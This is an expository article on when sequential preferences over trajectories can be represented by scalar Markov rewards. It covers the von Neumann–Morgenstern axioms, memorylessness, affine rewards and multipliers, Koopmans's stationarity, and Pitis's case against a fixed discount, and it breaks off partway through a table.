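# When Sequential Preferences Admit a Scalar Reward and When They Need a Vector

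## Trajectories, lotteries and what it means for a reward to represent preferences

Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn to act from experience, usually defines a task by assigning a number, called a reward, to each event. The program's goal is to make the accumulated total as large as possible. Decision theorists start instead with a person's preferences among uncertain prospects and look for numbers that reproduce them. The theory of sequential preferences combines these approaches to determine which rankings of whole courses of events can be represented by one number per event, and which need several, kept in order of priority.

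The theory rests on a theorem, proved by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, that gives the exact conditions under which one number per outcome captures a person's preferences among gambles. Since 2019, several groups have extended it to outcomes that unfold step by step. Roughly, they found that with one further condition, on how the past bears on the future, the number for a whole course of events can be split into rewards for single events. If continuity, one of the original conditions, fails, vectors replace the numbers.

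### A decision process and its lotteries

A Markov decision process models repeated choice. At each step the decision maker is in some state and picks an action. The current state and action alone determine the probability of each outcome and next state.

A courier with one parcel chooses at the depot between a back lane and the main road. The lane is slow but leads straight to the customer. The main road leads to a café halfway, and the ride there is fast with probability 0.8 and runs into a jam with probability 0.2. At the café, the courier either takes a break before delivering or goes straight on. The states are the depot, the café and the customer's door. The café is one state whether or not there was a jam, because the ride there doesn't affect what can happen afterwards.

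An event is what happens in one step, and here there are five kinds: slow, fast, jam, break and go. The term comes from *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), where the process emits events instead of the usual rewards so that rewards can be derived rather than assumed. Other papers describe steps slightly differently. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state, while *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of an observation and an action.

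A trajectory is a finite sequence of events, such as (fast, break). Unfinished sequences like (fast) count too, and so does the empty trajectory, in which nothing has happened yet. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in general it may look at everything that has happened so far. Together with the process, a policy produces a lottery, that is, a probability distribution over trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product, step by step, of the policy's probability for the action and the process's probability for what follows. If the courier takes the main road and always has a break, the lottery is

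0.8 (fast, break) + 0.2 (jam, break),

where the plus sign only lists the possibilities. A courier who has a break after a fast ride but goes on after a jam faces 0.8 (fast, break) + 0.2 (jam, go). The lane gives (slow) for certain.

In this theory, preferences rank lotteries over trajectories without reference to the process. Bowling and colleagues say that the goal determines which histories are desirable and the environment determines which are possible. They assume that a person ranks policies only by the lotteries those policies produce. Two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches are therefore equally good. For example, if a courier always takes the lane and so never reaches the café, what they would have done at the café doesn't affect how good their policy is. For processes that never end, Bowling and colleagues compare the lotteries over the first n steps, and count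 one policy as at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good for all sufficiently large n.

### The four axioms

We write A ≿ B when the decision maker finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, A ≻ B when A is strictly better, and A ≈ B when the two are equally good. A utility u represents these preferences if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≿ B. The axioms concern lotteries because a ranking of trajectories is not enough to choose between policies. If someone ranks x above y above z, we still don't know whether they would take y for certain or a coin toss between x and z, and most choices between policies are of this kind.

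Completeness means that for any two lotteries A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana satisfies it, because indifference means that both hold, but someone torn between a job abroad and one near their parents may not. If a small raise in one salary leaves them just as torn, they found the jobs hard to compare rather than equally good, since a raise would have settled the choice between equally good jobs.

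Transitivity means that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Suppose someone prefers a car to a boat, a boat to a bicycle and a bicycle to a car. They would pay a little for each swap and end up with the vehicle they started with and less money. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, cites this exploitation, called a "money pump", when explaining the axiom.

Independence concerns mixtures such as αA + (1−α)C, the lottery that yields A with probability α and C otherwise. It requires that A ≿ B exactly when αA + (1−α)C ≿ αB + (1−α)C, for every C and every α above 0 and up to 1. Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with fruit. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip of the same coin that gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, however the coin is weighted. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend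 the axiom by imagining that the coin has already landed but is still covered. Your choice matters only if the coin shows heads, and in that case you want the apple.

People do violate independence, most famously in the Allais paradox. Many people choose a certain million over a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also choose a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. Within each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, so independence requires people to choose the same way in both. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by separating the statement of a goal from the behaviour of people pursuing it. That response works for someone who, on seeing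 the conflict, would call one of their choices a mistake, but it is less convincing for someone who stands by both.

Continuity means that if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some mixture αA + (1−α)C, with α between 0 and 1, is as good as B. For example, if you prefer apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, there is some α at which you are indifferent between getting a banana and a lottery that gives you an apple with probability α and chocolate otherwise.

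Li, who checked a version of the theorem with the proof assistant Lean 4, states this last axiom too strongly. Li assumes that whenever A ≿ B ≿ C and A ≻ C, one mixture of A and C is strictly better than B and another is strictly worse. If B is A itself, some mixture of A and the inferior C must be strictly better than A, which independence rules out. Taken literally, Li's axioms can therefore hold only for someone who is indifferent among all lotteries. Applying the axiom only when A ≻ B ≻ C removes the problem.

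### How break-even probabilities fix a utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some linear utility represents them. Linear means that the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes:

u(A) = Σ A(τ) u(τ),

where the sum runs over trajectories τ and A(τ) is the probability of τ under A.

The construction behind it can be done by hand. Suppose the courier's favourite trajectory is (fast, break) and the least favourite is (jam, break), which means resting when already late. Give them utilities 1 and 0. By continuity, every other trajectory is exactly as good as some mixture of these two, and its utility is the probability of the favourite in that mixture. If the courier is indifferent between (jam, go) and a 30% chance of (fast, break) with a 70% chance of (jam, break), then (jam, go) has utility 0.3. The courier's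 answers for all the trajectories that matter here might be as follows.

| Trajectory | Break-even probability, u | The same utility rescaled, 10u − 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (fast, break) | 1 | 5 |
| (fast, go) | 0.8 | 3 |
| (fast) | 0.7 | 2 |
| (slow) | 0.6 | 1 |
| empty | 0.5 | 0 |
| (jam, go) | 0.3 | −2 |
| (jam) | 0.2 | −3 |
| (jam, break) | 0 | −5 |

Independence extends these numbers to lotteries, because it lets the courier replace any trajectory in a lottery with an equally good mixture. Replacing (jam, go) with its 30–70 mixture turns 0.8 (fast, break) + 0.2 (jam, go) into a gamble between the best and the worst trajectory, with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 of the best. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a gamble between the same two trajectories, and a gamble with a higher chance of the best trajectory is better. That chance is the lottery's expected utility. Always having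 a break has an expected utility of 0.80, always going on 0.70, and the lane 0.60, all below 0.86, so the courier should take the main road and have a break only after a fast ride.

### Why the utility is unique up to scale and shift

The values 1 and 0 for the two extremes were arbitrary. The last column of the table uses 5 and −5 and gives the same ranking of lotteries. The second half of the theorem is that any other linear utility for the same preferences has the form au + b, where a > 0.

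Bowling and colleagues prove it from the break-even probabilities. Let u and v be two linear utilities for the same preferences, and let c be the break-even probability of a trajectory τ. This c belongs to the preferences and is therefore the same for both functions, so

u(τ) = c u(best) + (1−c) u(worst), and v(τ) = c v(best) + (1−c) v(worst).

Solving the second equation for c and substituting into the first gives u(τ) = a v(τ) + b, where a is the ratio of u(best) − u(worst) to v(best) − v(worst). Both differences are positive, so a is too. When trajectories can grow without limit, there may be no best or worst one, but any two of unequal rank can serve as reference points. If a trajectory is better than both, the better reference point is equivalent to some mixture of that trajectory and the worse reference point.

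A transformation that stretches some parts of the scale more than others is not permitted, because it can reverse preferences between gambles. Squaring the first column of numbers keeps the order of the trajectories, but it lowers (slow) from 0.6 to 0.36, while an even chance of the best and the worst stays at 0.5. The squared numbers therefore rank the gamble above (slow), although the courier preferred (slow). Every permitted change preserves ratios of differences. For example, the step from (fast, go) to (fast, break) is 0.4 times the step from (jam, go) to (fast, go) in both columns.

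If putting the same event before every lottery does not change their ranking, then the utilities with and without that event represent the same preferences, so one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Much of the later theory depends on this fact.

### Two questions inside the reward hypothesis

The standard assumption of reinforcement learning is the reward hypothesis, named by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. This raises two separate questions. The first is whether whole trajectories can be assigned numbers whose expected value ranks lotteries correctly. The second is whether those numbers can be built up from Markov rewards, which depend only on the current event.

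Skalse and Abate argue in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that no scalar, Markovian reward can express certain multi-objective tasks, risk-averse tasks, and tasks they call modal. A task can lack such a reward for two reasons. Its preferences may violate one of the four axioms, so that no linear utility exists, or a linear utility may exist but not split into separate numbers for separate events. The two cases have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them when reading claims that the reward hypothesis fails.

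The four axioms settle the first question, and they also supply a reward of sorts. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for an event e after a trajectory τ as the change in utility when e is appended:

r(e; τ) = u(τ·e) − u(τ).

When we add these rewards along a trajectory, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the whole trajectory minus that of the empty one. With the rescaled numbers, the courier gets a reward of 2 for a fast ride and 3 for the break after it, for a total of 5, the utility of (fast, break). A jam gives −3 and a break after it −2, for a total of −5. This requires only the four axioms, so if any received number counts as a reward, the hypothesis holds trivially for everyone who satisfies them.

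Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, ask what a reward of 7 means. They compare rewards to the expressions of a language and preferences to what the expressions refer to. Many utilities fit the same preferences, so no single value has meaning by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing when they refer to the same ordering. The courier's break after a fast ride is worth 3 in one column of the table and 0.3 in the other, but the courier's preferences are the same in both. The sign of a reward is still meaningful when the reward is defined as a difference of utilities, because subtraction cancels the constant b and leaves only the scale a. A positive reward then means that the event makes the trajectory better than it was before.

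This reward is hard to compute because it depends on τ. A break is worth 3 after a fast ride and −2 after a jam, so whoever computes the reward has to remember the ride. In longer processes, the event that matters may lie arbitrarily far back. With five kinds of event, there are about 95 trillion trajectories of length 20, and the four axioms alone allow the utility of each to be independent of all the others. Bowling and colleagues point out that a decision maker with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. Having an outside observer supply it doesn't help, because the observer would need the same memory.

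The best policy can also depend on how a state was reached. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a small process in which two routes meet in one state and then part again, and show that the four axioms allow someone to prefer one continuation after the first route and the other after the second. Similarly, the courier at the café wants a break after a fast ride but wants to go on after a jam. No fixed pair of rewards for break and go, added to what came before, can express both preferences, because the first requires the reward for break to be larger and the second requires it to be smaller. Ruling out such reversals requires memorylessness, a condition beyond the four axioms.

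## How memorylessness turns a utility for whole trajectories into rewards per event

The courier who wants a break after a fast ride but not after a jam lets the past reverse a later preference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude such reversals with one further axiom. Write τ·L for the lottery L with the trajectory τ put in front of every trajectory in it. For example, putting (jam) in front of ½ (break) + ½ (go) gives ½ (jam, break) + ½ (jam, go). Memorylessness requires that, for every trajectory τ that ends in a state s and all lotteries L and M that start from s,

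τ·L ≿ τ·M exactly when L ≿ M.

At the café, the courier must therefore rank taking a break and going on in the same order whether they arrived after a fast ride, arrived after a jam, or started there. The axiom allows the strength of the preference to vary, so the courier may care a lot about the break after a fast ride and very little after a jam, as long as they prefer it to going on both times.

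The theorem is that preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and memorylessness if and only if each event e has a number r(e) and a positive number γ(e) such that the rule

u(empty) = 0 and u(e·τ) = r(e) + γ(e) u(τ)

defines a linear utility for those preferences. The number r(e) is the event's reward, and γ(e) is its reward multiplier, which scales the utility of everything after it. Pitis had derived an equivalent recursion in 2019 from a different set of axioms. For three events, the rule gives

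u(e₁, e₂, e₃) = r(e₁) + γ(e₁) r(e₂) + γ(e₁) γ(e₂) r(e₃).

Under memorylessness, ten numbers (a reward r(e) and a multiplier for each of the courier's five kinds of event) determine the utilities of all 95 trillion trajectories of length 20. Adding an event e to the end of a trajectory changes its utility by r(e) times the product of all earlier multipliers, so computing the change requires remembering only that product instead of the whole past.

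### The proof

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supplies a linear utility u, which we can shift so that u(empty) = 0.

For a fixed event e, the function v(L) = u(e·L) gives the utility of L when e comes first. v is linear because putting e in front of a mixture of lotteries is the same as putting e in front of each lottery and then mixing them. It also ranks lotteries as u does, because v(L) ≥ v(M) exactly when e·L ≿ e·M, and by memorylessness this holds exactly when L ≿ M.

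So u and v are two linear utilities for the same preferences. Two such utilities can differ only by a positive scale and a shift, so there are numbers γ > 0 and r with

u(e·L) = r + γ u(L)

for every lottery L that can follow e. The scale and the shift depend on e but not on L. They are the multiplier γ(e) and the reward r(e). If L is the empty trajectory, the equation becomes u(e) = r(e), so the reward for an event is the utility of that event on its own.

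Conversely, if utilities follow the rule, putting e in front of two lotteries multiplies both utilities by the same positive number and adds the same constant to both. Their order stays the same, so memorylessness holds.

Choosing a different scale for u rescales every reward but leaves the multipliers alone, because a multiplier is a ratio of utility differences:

γ(e) = [u(e·L) − u(e·M)] / [u(L) − u(M)].

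The preferences therefore determine the multiplier for each event e unless everything that can follow e is exactly as good as the empty trajectory. In that case, the multiplier only multiplies zero, so it can be any positive number.

### An example in which order matters

Take two events with r(a) = 2, γ(a) = 0.5, r(b) = 1 and γ(b) = 3. We can think of a as a holiday that uses up someone's savings, and of b as a training course that makes what comes later count for more. Then

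u(a, b) = 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and u(b, a) = 1 + 3 × 2 = 7.

A plain sum of the rewards is 3 in both cases. Choosing other rewards for a and b wouldn't help, because a sum is the same in either order.

The multipliers also affect choices between lotteries. Having a instead of nothing adds 2 to utility at the start but 6 after b. This person should therefore be indifferent between ¼ (b, a) + ¾ (empty) and ¼ (b) + ¾ (a), since both have an expected utility of 1.75. An interviewer could find the multiplier of 3 by varying the odds until the person became indifferent.

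A multiplier above 1 magnifies later losses as well as later gains. If a third event c has a reward of −2, it contributes −6 after b, so (b, c) has a utility of −5, although b alone has a utility of 1.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a decision process with a reward and a multiplier for each event an affine-reward MDP. It becomes an ordinary MDP with summed rewards when every multiplier is 1, and a process with a fixed discount when all events share one multiplier below 1, but memorylessness alone doesn't imply either condition.

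### A Markov environment does not make preferences memoryless

An environment has the Markov property when the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Preferences can violate memorylessness even in such an environment, as the courier's do at the café.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe a process in which two routes meet in a middle state and then part again. At each stage, the "upper" option is the one that is better on its own. Memorylessness requires that if someone prefers the upper final state when starting from the middle, they also prefer it after taking either route there.

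Memorylessness does not require two upper steps to be better than two lower ones. Suppose the upper first step has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 4, while the lower first step has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. Let the final step be worth −1 if it is upper and −2 if it is lower. The upper final step is better in both cases, giving −3 rather than −7 after the upper first step and −1 rather than −2 after the lower one. But two upper steps give −3 and two lower steps give −2, because the upper first step also quadruples the loss that follows. Plain sums rule this out, so they require more than memorylessness.

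Preferences can also be memoryless in an environment that lacks the Markov property. Suppose a courier always prefers a break, but a jam on the first leg makes a jam on the second more likely unless the courier sets off at once. The best action at the café then depends on the ride there, but only because the ride is evidence about traffic. Adding the ride to the state description restores the Markov property. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest enlarging the state in the same way when preferences depend on the past.

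### Terminal events and the version without states

Shakerinava and colleagues restated the axiom in 2025 for sequences of events, with no mention of states. For each event e, they require that one of two conditions hold:

- e·L ≿ e·M exactly when L ≿ M, for all lotteries L and M; or
- e·L ≈ e·M for all lotteries L and M.

An event that meets the latter condition is terminal, meaning nothing after it makes any difference. Then v(L) = u(e·L) is constant, so the multiplier is zero and u(e·τ) = r(e) for every τ. For scalar utilities, the recursion is otherwise the same as before.

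The 2025 version needs this clause because any event may follow any other. Suppose an accident destroys the parcel and the courier no longer cares what happens. The outcomes still include sequences where a fast ride or a break follows the accident, and the courier is indifferent among them. In the 2022 version, a trajectory can continue only from the state it has reached. The accident leads to a state from which every continuation is as good as the empty trajectory, so the original axiom holds without an exception.

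A terminal event must make everything after it irrelevant. Suppose the accident made speed irrelevant but the courier still wanted breaks. A courier who would normally give up a break for a fast ride would now choose the break. The accident would have reversed a preference, which would violate memorylessness.

The 2022 version compares only lotteries that start from the state where τ ended, and it attaches a reward to each combination of state, action and next state. A break can therefore have different rewards at the café and the depot. However, this version has a separate empty trajectory for each state, and the theorem assigns utility 0 to all of them. This assumes that, before anything has happened, being at the depot is exactly as good as being at the customer's door.

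Someone who would rather start at the door violates that assumption. Let φ(s) be the utility of the empty trajectory at state s, and subtract φ(s) from the utility of every trajectory that starts there. The adjusted utilities satisfy the recursion with the same multipliers, and the reward for an event e that starts in s becomes u(e) − φ(s). The adjusted utilities still correctly rank lotteries that share a starting state, but they may misrank lotteries with different starting states.

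The 2025 version has only one empty sequence, so we are free to give it utility 0. But it makes stronger assumptions in other respects. The courier must have preferences over all finite sequences, including ones that no process in this town could produce, such as (slow, jam, slow). An event must also have the same reward and multiplier wherever it occurs, unless its description includes the place. These assumptions allow the same rewards to work in any process that produces these events. Shakerinava and colleagues consider separating rewards from the process useful when the environment is complex or unknown.

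### Koopmans's stationarity

Economists had been using a similar condition since 1960. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) studied consumption programs, which specify what someone consumes in each period of an infinite future. He assumed continuity, sensitivity, stationarity, no complementarity between periods, and the existence of a best and a worst program. He showed that, for broad classes of programs, these postulates imply impatience, a preference for having satisfactions earlier.

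In the formulation of Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, stationarity requires that

(α, x) ≿ (α, y) exactly when x ≿ y,

for every first consumption α and all programs x and y. This is memorylessness with amounts of consumption in place of events. Koopmans divided the condition into two parts. He imposed stationarity for one particular first consumption and separately required that the ranking of later consumption not depend on the first. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that the two parts together are equivalent to the single condition.

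Someone can satisfy one part without the other. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the example of a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. Under stationarity, the planner must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. A person who takes the single apple today but would wait the extra day a month from now violates stationarity, even if nothing that happens during the month affects their choice. That person also violates memorylessness, because both of the later options begin with the same 30 uneventful days. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model and note that observed violations led to interest in alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting.

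Koopmans's programs contain no lotteries, and his utility has a looser form as a result. Beals and Koopmans (1967), in *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology*, write it as

U(x₁, x₂, …) = V(x₁, U(x₂, x₃, …)),

where V increases with the utility of the future but need not be a straight line in it. The proof for rewards shows why. Without lotteries, the utilities with and without the common beginning still rank futures in the same way, but any increasing transformation of a utility does that. Only preferences over lotteries narrow the possible differences to a scale and a shift.

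Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, carried the postulates over to lotteries and obtained

U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c) U(y),

where c is consumption now and y is the rest of the program. This is the recursion that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved for decision processes 39 years later, with v(c) as the reward and B(c) as the multiplier. They cite Koopmans's stationarity as a related condition, but Epstein's theorem is a closer precedent.

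In Epstein's theorem, B(c) is always below 1 because utility is continuous. If n periods of the same consumption c precede two different futures, the utilities of the resulting programs differ by B(c)ⁿ times the original difference. As n grows, both programs approach constant consumption of c, so continuity requires the difference to shrink to zero. This notion of continuity makes the distant future insignificant by assumption, but Epstein shows that a modified version of the theorem holds without that assumption. The theorem for finite trajectories has no such continuity condition, so it allows multipliers such as γ(b) = 3.

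Bleichrodt and colleagues found that Koopmans never stated which infinite programs the preferences cover, and that his axioms unexpectedly force utility to be bounded. Utility over finite trajectories can be unbounded. In the earlier example, repeating b gives utilities of 1, 4, 13, 40 and so on, which grow without limit. But convergence becomes a problem again when a policy can run forever.

### Why the current state is enough for choosing well

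Suppose a decision maker has reached state s by a trajectory τ, and let τ′ be what happens from then on. Repeated use of the recursion gives

u(τ·τ′) = u(τ) + γ(τ) u(τ′),

where γ(τ) is the product of the multipliers along τ. No later choice can change u(τ), and γ(τ) is positive, so the plan with the highest expected total also has the highest expected u(τ′). By the Markov property, the probabilities of what follows under any given plan depend only on s. The best plans from s are therefore the same for every τ. If τ contains a terminal event, γ(τ) is zero and all plans are equally good, so the decision maker can still ignore the past.

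Give the courier rewards of 2 for a fast ride, −3 for a jam, 2 for a break and 1 for going on. Let the fast ride have a multiplier of 1.5 and the jam one of 0.5. A break is better by 1.5 after a fast ride and by 0.5 after a jam, so the courier should always have one. The café is then worth 2, and the main road is worth

0.8 × (2 + 1.5 × 2) + 0.2 × (−3 + 0.5 × 2) = 3.6.

Continuing after a jam would lower this to 3.5. Epstein drew the same conclusion for economic planning, where decisions depend on the past through accumulated assets, which serve as the current state, but not directly on past consumption.

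For processes that may never end, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an infinite trajectory as the limit of the utilities of its first T events. A policy's value in a state is its expected utility when it starts there. Their result that some optimal policy depends only on the current state assumes that these values exist for every policy and every state. This assumption can fail when, for example, rewards alternate between 1 and −1 and all multipliers are 1, because the utility then alternates between 1 and 0 and has no limit.

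Even when all the values exist, the proof has a gap. It takes an optimal policy for each starting state and combines their first actions into one policy, which may not be optimal. For example, a decision maker in some state might be able to wait, with a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, or stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. The value of a policy is then the probability that it ever stops. Waiting once and then stopping is optimal, with a value of 1, but a policy that repeats its first action waits forever and has a value of 0. The result itself still holds in this example, because stopping at once is also optimal and depends only on the current state.

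An optimal policy may also not exist. If there are infinitely many actions, and the nth ends the process with a reward of 1 − 1/n, then every action is worse than the next.

Shakerinava and colleagues avoid these problems by considering only finite processes in which every multiplier is below 1. The effect of anything more than n steps away shrinks towards zero as n grows, so values exist, and repeating an optimal first action cannot lead to endless postponement unless postponing forever is optimal. If waiting has a multiplier of 0.9 in the example, waiting once before stopping lowers the value from 1 to 0.9. Stopping is therefore the only optimal first action, and the policy of always stopping is optimal.

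## What must be added to get a plain sum or a fixed discount

Memorylessness lets an event have any positive multiplier. Reinforcement learning usually allows only a plain sum of rewards or a fixed discount, which multiplies everything after each step by the same factor, such as 0.9. Both forms need conditions on how strong a preference is, as well as on which option is preferred.

### Temporal γ-indifference

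An axiom about preferences can't refer to utilities, so Bowling and colleagues express strength of preference through probabilities. Suppose a jam halves how much the courier cares about what follows. In one lottery, a jam comes first with probability p, and the courier then goes on if there was a jam and has a break if there wasn't. A second lottery swaps the two, so that the courier has a break after a jam and goes on otherwise. The courier gains from the swap if there is a jam and loses twice as much if there isn't. The swap therefore makes no difference overall if a jam is twice as likely as no jam, that is, if p = 2/3.

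For an event with multiplier γ(e), the gain and the loss balance when pγ(e) = 1 − p, so p = 1/(1+γ(e)). Temporal γ-indifference requires each event e to have a number γ(e) from 0 to 1 such that, with this p,

p (e·L) + (1−p) M ≈ p (e·M) + (1−p) L

for all lotteries L and M. The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if the rule

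u(empty) = 0 and u(e·τ) = r(e) + γ(e) u(τ), with 0 ≤ γ(e) ≤ 1,

defines a linear utility for them.

To prove it, take a linear utility with u(empty) = 0, and let L be a trajectory τ and M the empty trajectory. The two sides of the indifference have the same expected utility. Multiplying both by 1+γ(e) gives

u(e·τ) + γ(e) u(empty) = u(e) + γ(e) u(τ),

which is the rule, with r(e) = u(e). Conversely, if the rule holds for trajectories, averaging extends it to lotteries. Then u(e·L) − γ(e) u(L) equals r(e) for every L, so

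u(e·L) + γ(e) u(M) = u(e·M) + γ(e) u(L).

Dividing by 1+γ(e) gives the indifference.

The proof is shorter than the one from memorylessness because the axiom already contains the multiplier. The axiom also sets the multiplier's upper limit at 1, so the theorem assumes this limit rather than deriving it. For example, someone for whom a training course triples the value of what comes later has memoryless preferences but violates temporal γ-indifference.

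If all events share one γ, the same argument gives u(e·τ) = r(e) + γu(τ), which is a fixed discount. Shakerinava and colleagues use this version of the axiom and prove that it also works for vector rewards.

### A multiplier of zero

Bowling and colleagues claim that if γ(e) may be any number from 0 upwards, their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness in its 2022 form, which has no exception for terminal events. This is false when γ(e) = 0. In that case p = 1, and temporal γ-indifference becomes

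e·L ≈ e·M for all L and M.

Suppose an accident has a multiplier of 0 and the courier otherwise prefers a break to going on. After the accident, the two are equally good, as temporal γ-indifference requires. The 2022 form of memorylessness requires the courier to still prefer the break, so these preferences satisfy temporal γ-indifference but violate memorylessness. The published proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the multiplier γ(e) is positive.

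The equivalence holds if all multipliers are positive. It also holds for nonnegative multipliers if we use the 2025 form of memorylessness, which also allows an event to make everything after it irrelevant. Zero multipliers matter in practice because Bowling and colleagues describe tasks that end as having a discount of zero on termination.

### Finding the multiplier by repeating an event

By the recursion, u(e, e) = r(e) + γ(e) r(e), and therefore

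γ(e) = u(e, e)/u(e) − 1.

The holiday in the earlier example has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5. One holiday has a utility of 2 and two have a utility of 3, which gives the multiplier as 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. The training course has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 3. One course has a utility of 1 and two have a utility of 4, which gives 4/1 − 1 = 3.

An interviewer can find the multiplier by asking one question: what chance of two holidays, with nothing otherwise, is as good as one holiday for certain? If the answer for an event e is q, then u(e) = q u(e, e), so γ(e) = 1/q − 1. The answer is 2/3 for the holiday and 1/4 for the course. Someone who adds rewards without discounting answers 1/2 for every event, and someone with a fixed discount of 0.9 answers 10/19 (about 0.53). For a terminal event the answer is 1, because repeating it changes nothing.

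Bowling and colleagues use the formula in an algorithm that sorts all events, their repetitions and the empty trajectory by preference. It then finds break-even probabilities between the best and the worst, and computes the rewards and multipliers from those probabilities. For the courier's five kinds of event, it needs only eleven trajectories.

The formula fails if u(e) = 0, because u(e, e) is then 0 as well. Waiting might be such an event. We can still find its multiplier by putting it before an event f with nonzero utility, because then u(e, f) = γ(e) u(f). The formula is also unreliable when u(e) is close to zero. If an interviewer measures u(e) as 0.02 and u(e, e) as 0.03, and each could be off by 0.01, the multiplier could be anything up to 3.

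### Additivity and plain sums

Memorylessness allows us to change what came before two whole lotteries. Additivity, an axiom of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, allows us to change it in one branch of each lottery while leaving the other branches alone. For trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in the same state, lotteries L and M that start there, any lotteries N and K, and any probability p,

p (τ₁·L) + (1−p) N ≿ p (τ₁·M) + (1−p) K

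must hold exactly when it holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Because N and K can differ, a preference for L over M may have to outweigh a preference for K over N. If τ₁ made the first preference stronger than τ₂ did, some choice of N and K would reveal it.

The proof that every multiplier must be 1 starts from a lottery that is trivially as good as itself:

½ τ + ½ (empty) ≈ ½ (empty) + ½ τ.

By additivity, we can put an event e in front of the first branch on each side:

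½ (e·τ) + ½ (empty) ≈ ½ (e) + ½ τ.

In terms of utilities, this means r(e) + γ(e) u(τ) = r(e) + u(τ). If some τ that can follow e has nonzero utility, then γ(e) = 1. If every such τ has utility 0, the multiplier has no effect and we can set it to 1.

Minimising expected riding time is a task of this kind. Ten minutes on the last leg are equally bad for the courier whether the first leg was fast or slow, so each event's reward is minus its duration. The courier can plan one leg without considering how long the others took.

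Maximizing a plain sum of rewards can still lead to discounted choices if the process might end at any time. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a discount of γ can be moved into the probability of termination. For example, a courier who earns 1 per delivery and has a 10% chance of losing the job after each one expects to earn 10 in total, which is also the value of an endless stream of 1s with a discount of 0.9. Choices alone may therefore not show whether someone cares less about later rewards or doubts that they will arrive.

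### Path-obliviousness and state potentials

Sometimes only the final state matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, freestyle swimming and tennis as examples, and contrast them with gymnastics, figure skating and diving, where judges score the performance itself. Under their axiom of path-obliviousness, the preference between two lotteries stays the same when we replace everything in one branch of each, including its starting state, as long as the two replacements share a starting state and each has the same final-state probabilities as the branch it replaces. The axiom implies additivity, and it makes any two trajectories with the same start and end equally good.

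If every state can be reached from some state s₀, the axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold exactly when there is a function φ, called a potential, such that a trajectory from s to s′ has utility

u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s).

We can construct φ by setting φ(s₀) to 0 and letting φ(s) be the utility of any trajectory from s₀ to s. The choice of trajectory doesn't matter, because all trajectories from s₀ to s are equally good. Suppose the depot has a potential of 0, the café 4 and the customer's door 10. Riding from the depot to the café earns 4, and riding on to the door earns 6. Taking the back lane from the depot to the door earns 10. Riding from the café back to the depot earns −4, so a round trip earns 0 in total.

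Whether a task is path-oblivious depends on what the state includes. Swimmers who finish in 50 and 60 seconds both end up at the wall, so a swimming race is path-oblivious only if the state includes the elapsed time.

### Pitis's case against a fixed discount

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asked whether rational preferences must have a fixed discount. Pitis applied preferences to prospects instead of trajectories because it's hard to judge a trajectory that risked a disaster that didn't happen. A prospect is a starting state and a policy, with all uncertainty still unresolved.

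Pitis assumed that preferences among prospects don't depend on the time or on the history, and added seven axioms. The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, written for strict preference. The others are:

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies are equally good in a state if they produce the same process from there.
- Dynamic consistency: taking an action doesn't change the ranking of plans for afterwards, as long as the result of the action is still unknown.
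- Horizon continuity: following policy Π for n steps and then switching to another policy approaches the utility of following Π forever as n grows.

From these, Pitis derived

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state and Γ(s, a) is a positive multiplier. Nothing in the axioms makes Γ the same for every state and action.

An example with three parallel paths along a cliff shows why the discount might vary. The walker goes on forever and can step down one path at a time but can't climb back up. The table's middle column gives the utilities that Pitis assigned to each walk. The last column gives the values from a fixed discount of 0.9, with rewards chosen so that the values match those utilities for every walk except the two that stay on the high or middle path forever.

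| Walk | Utility | Value with discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, down at once | 80 | 80 |
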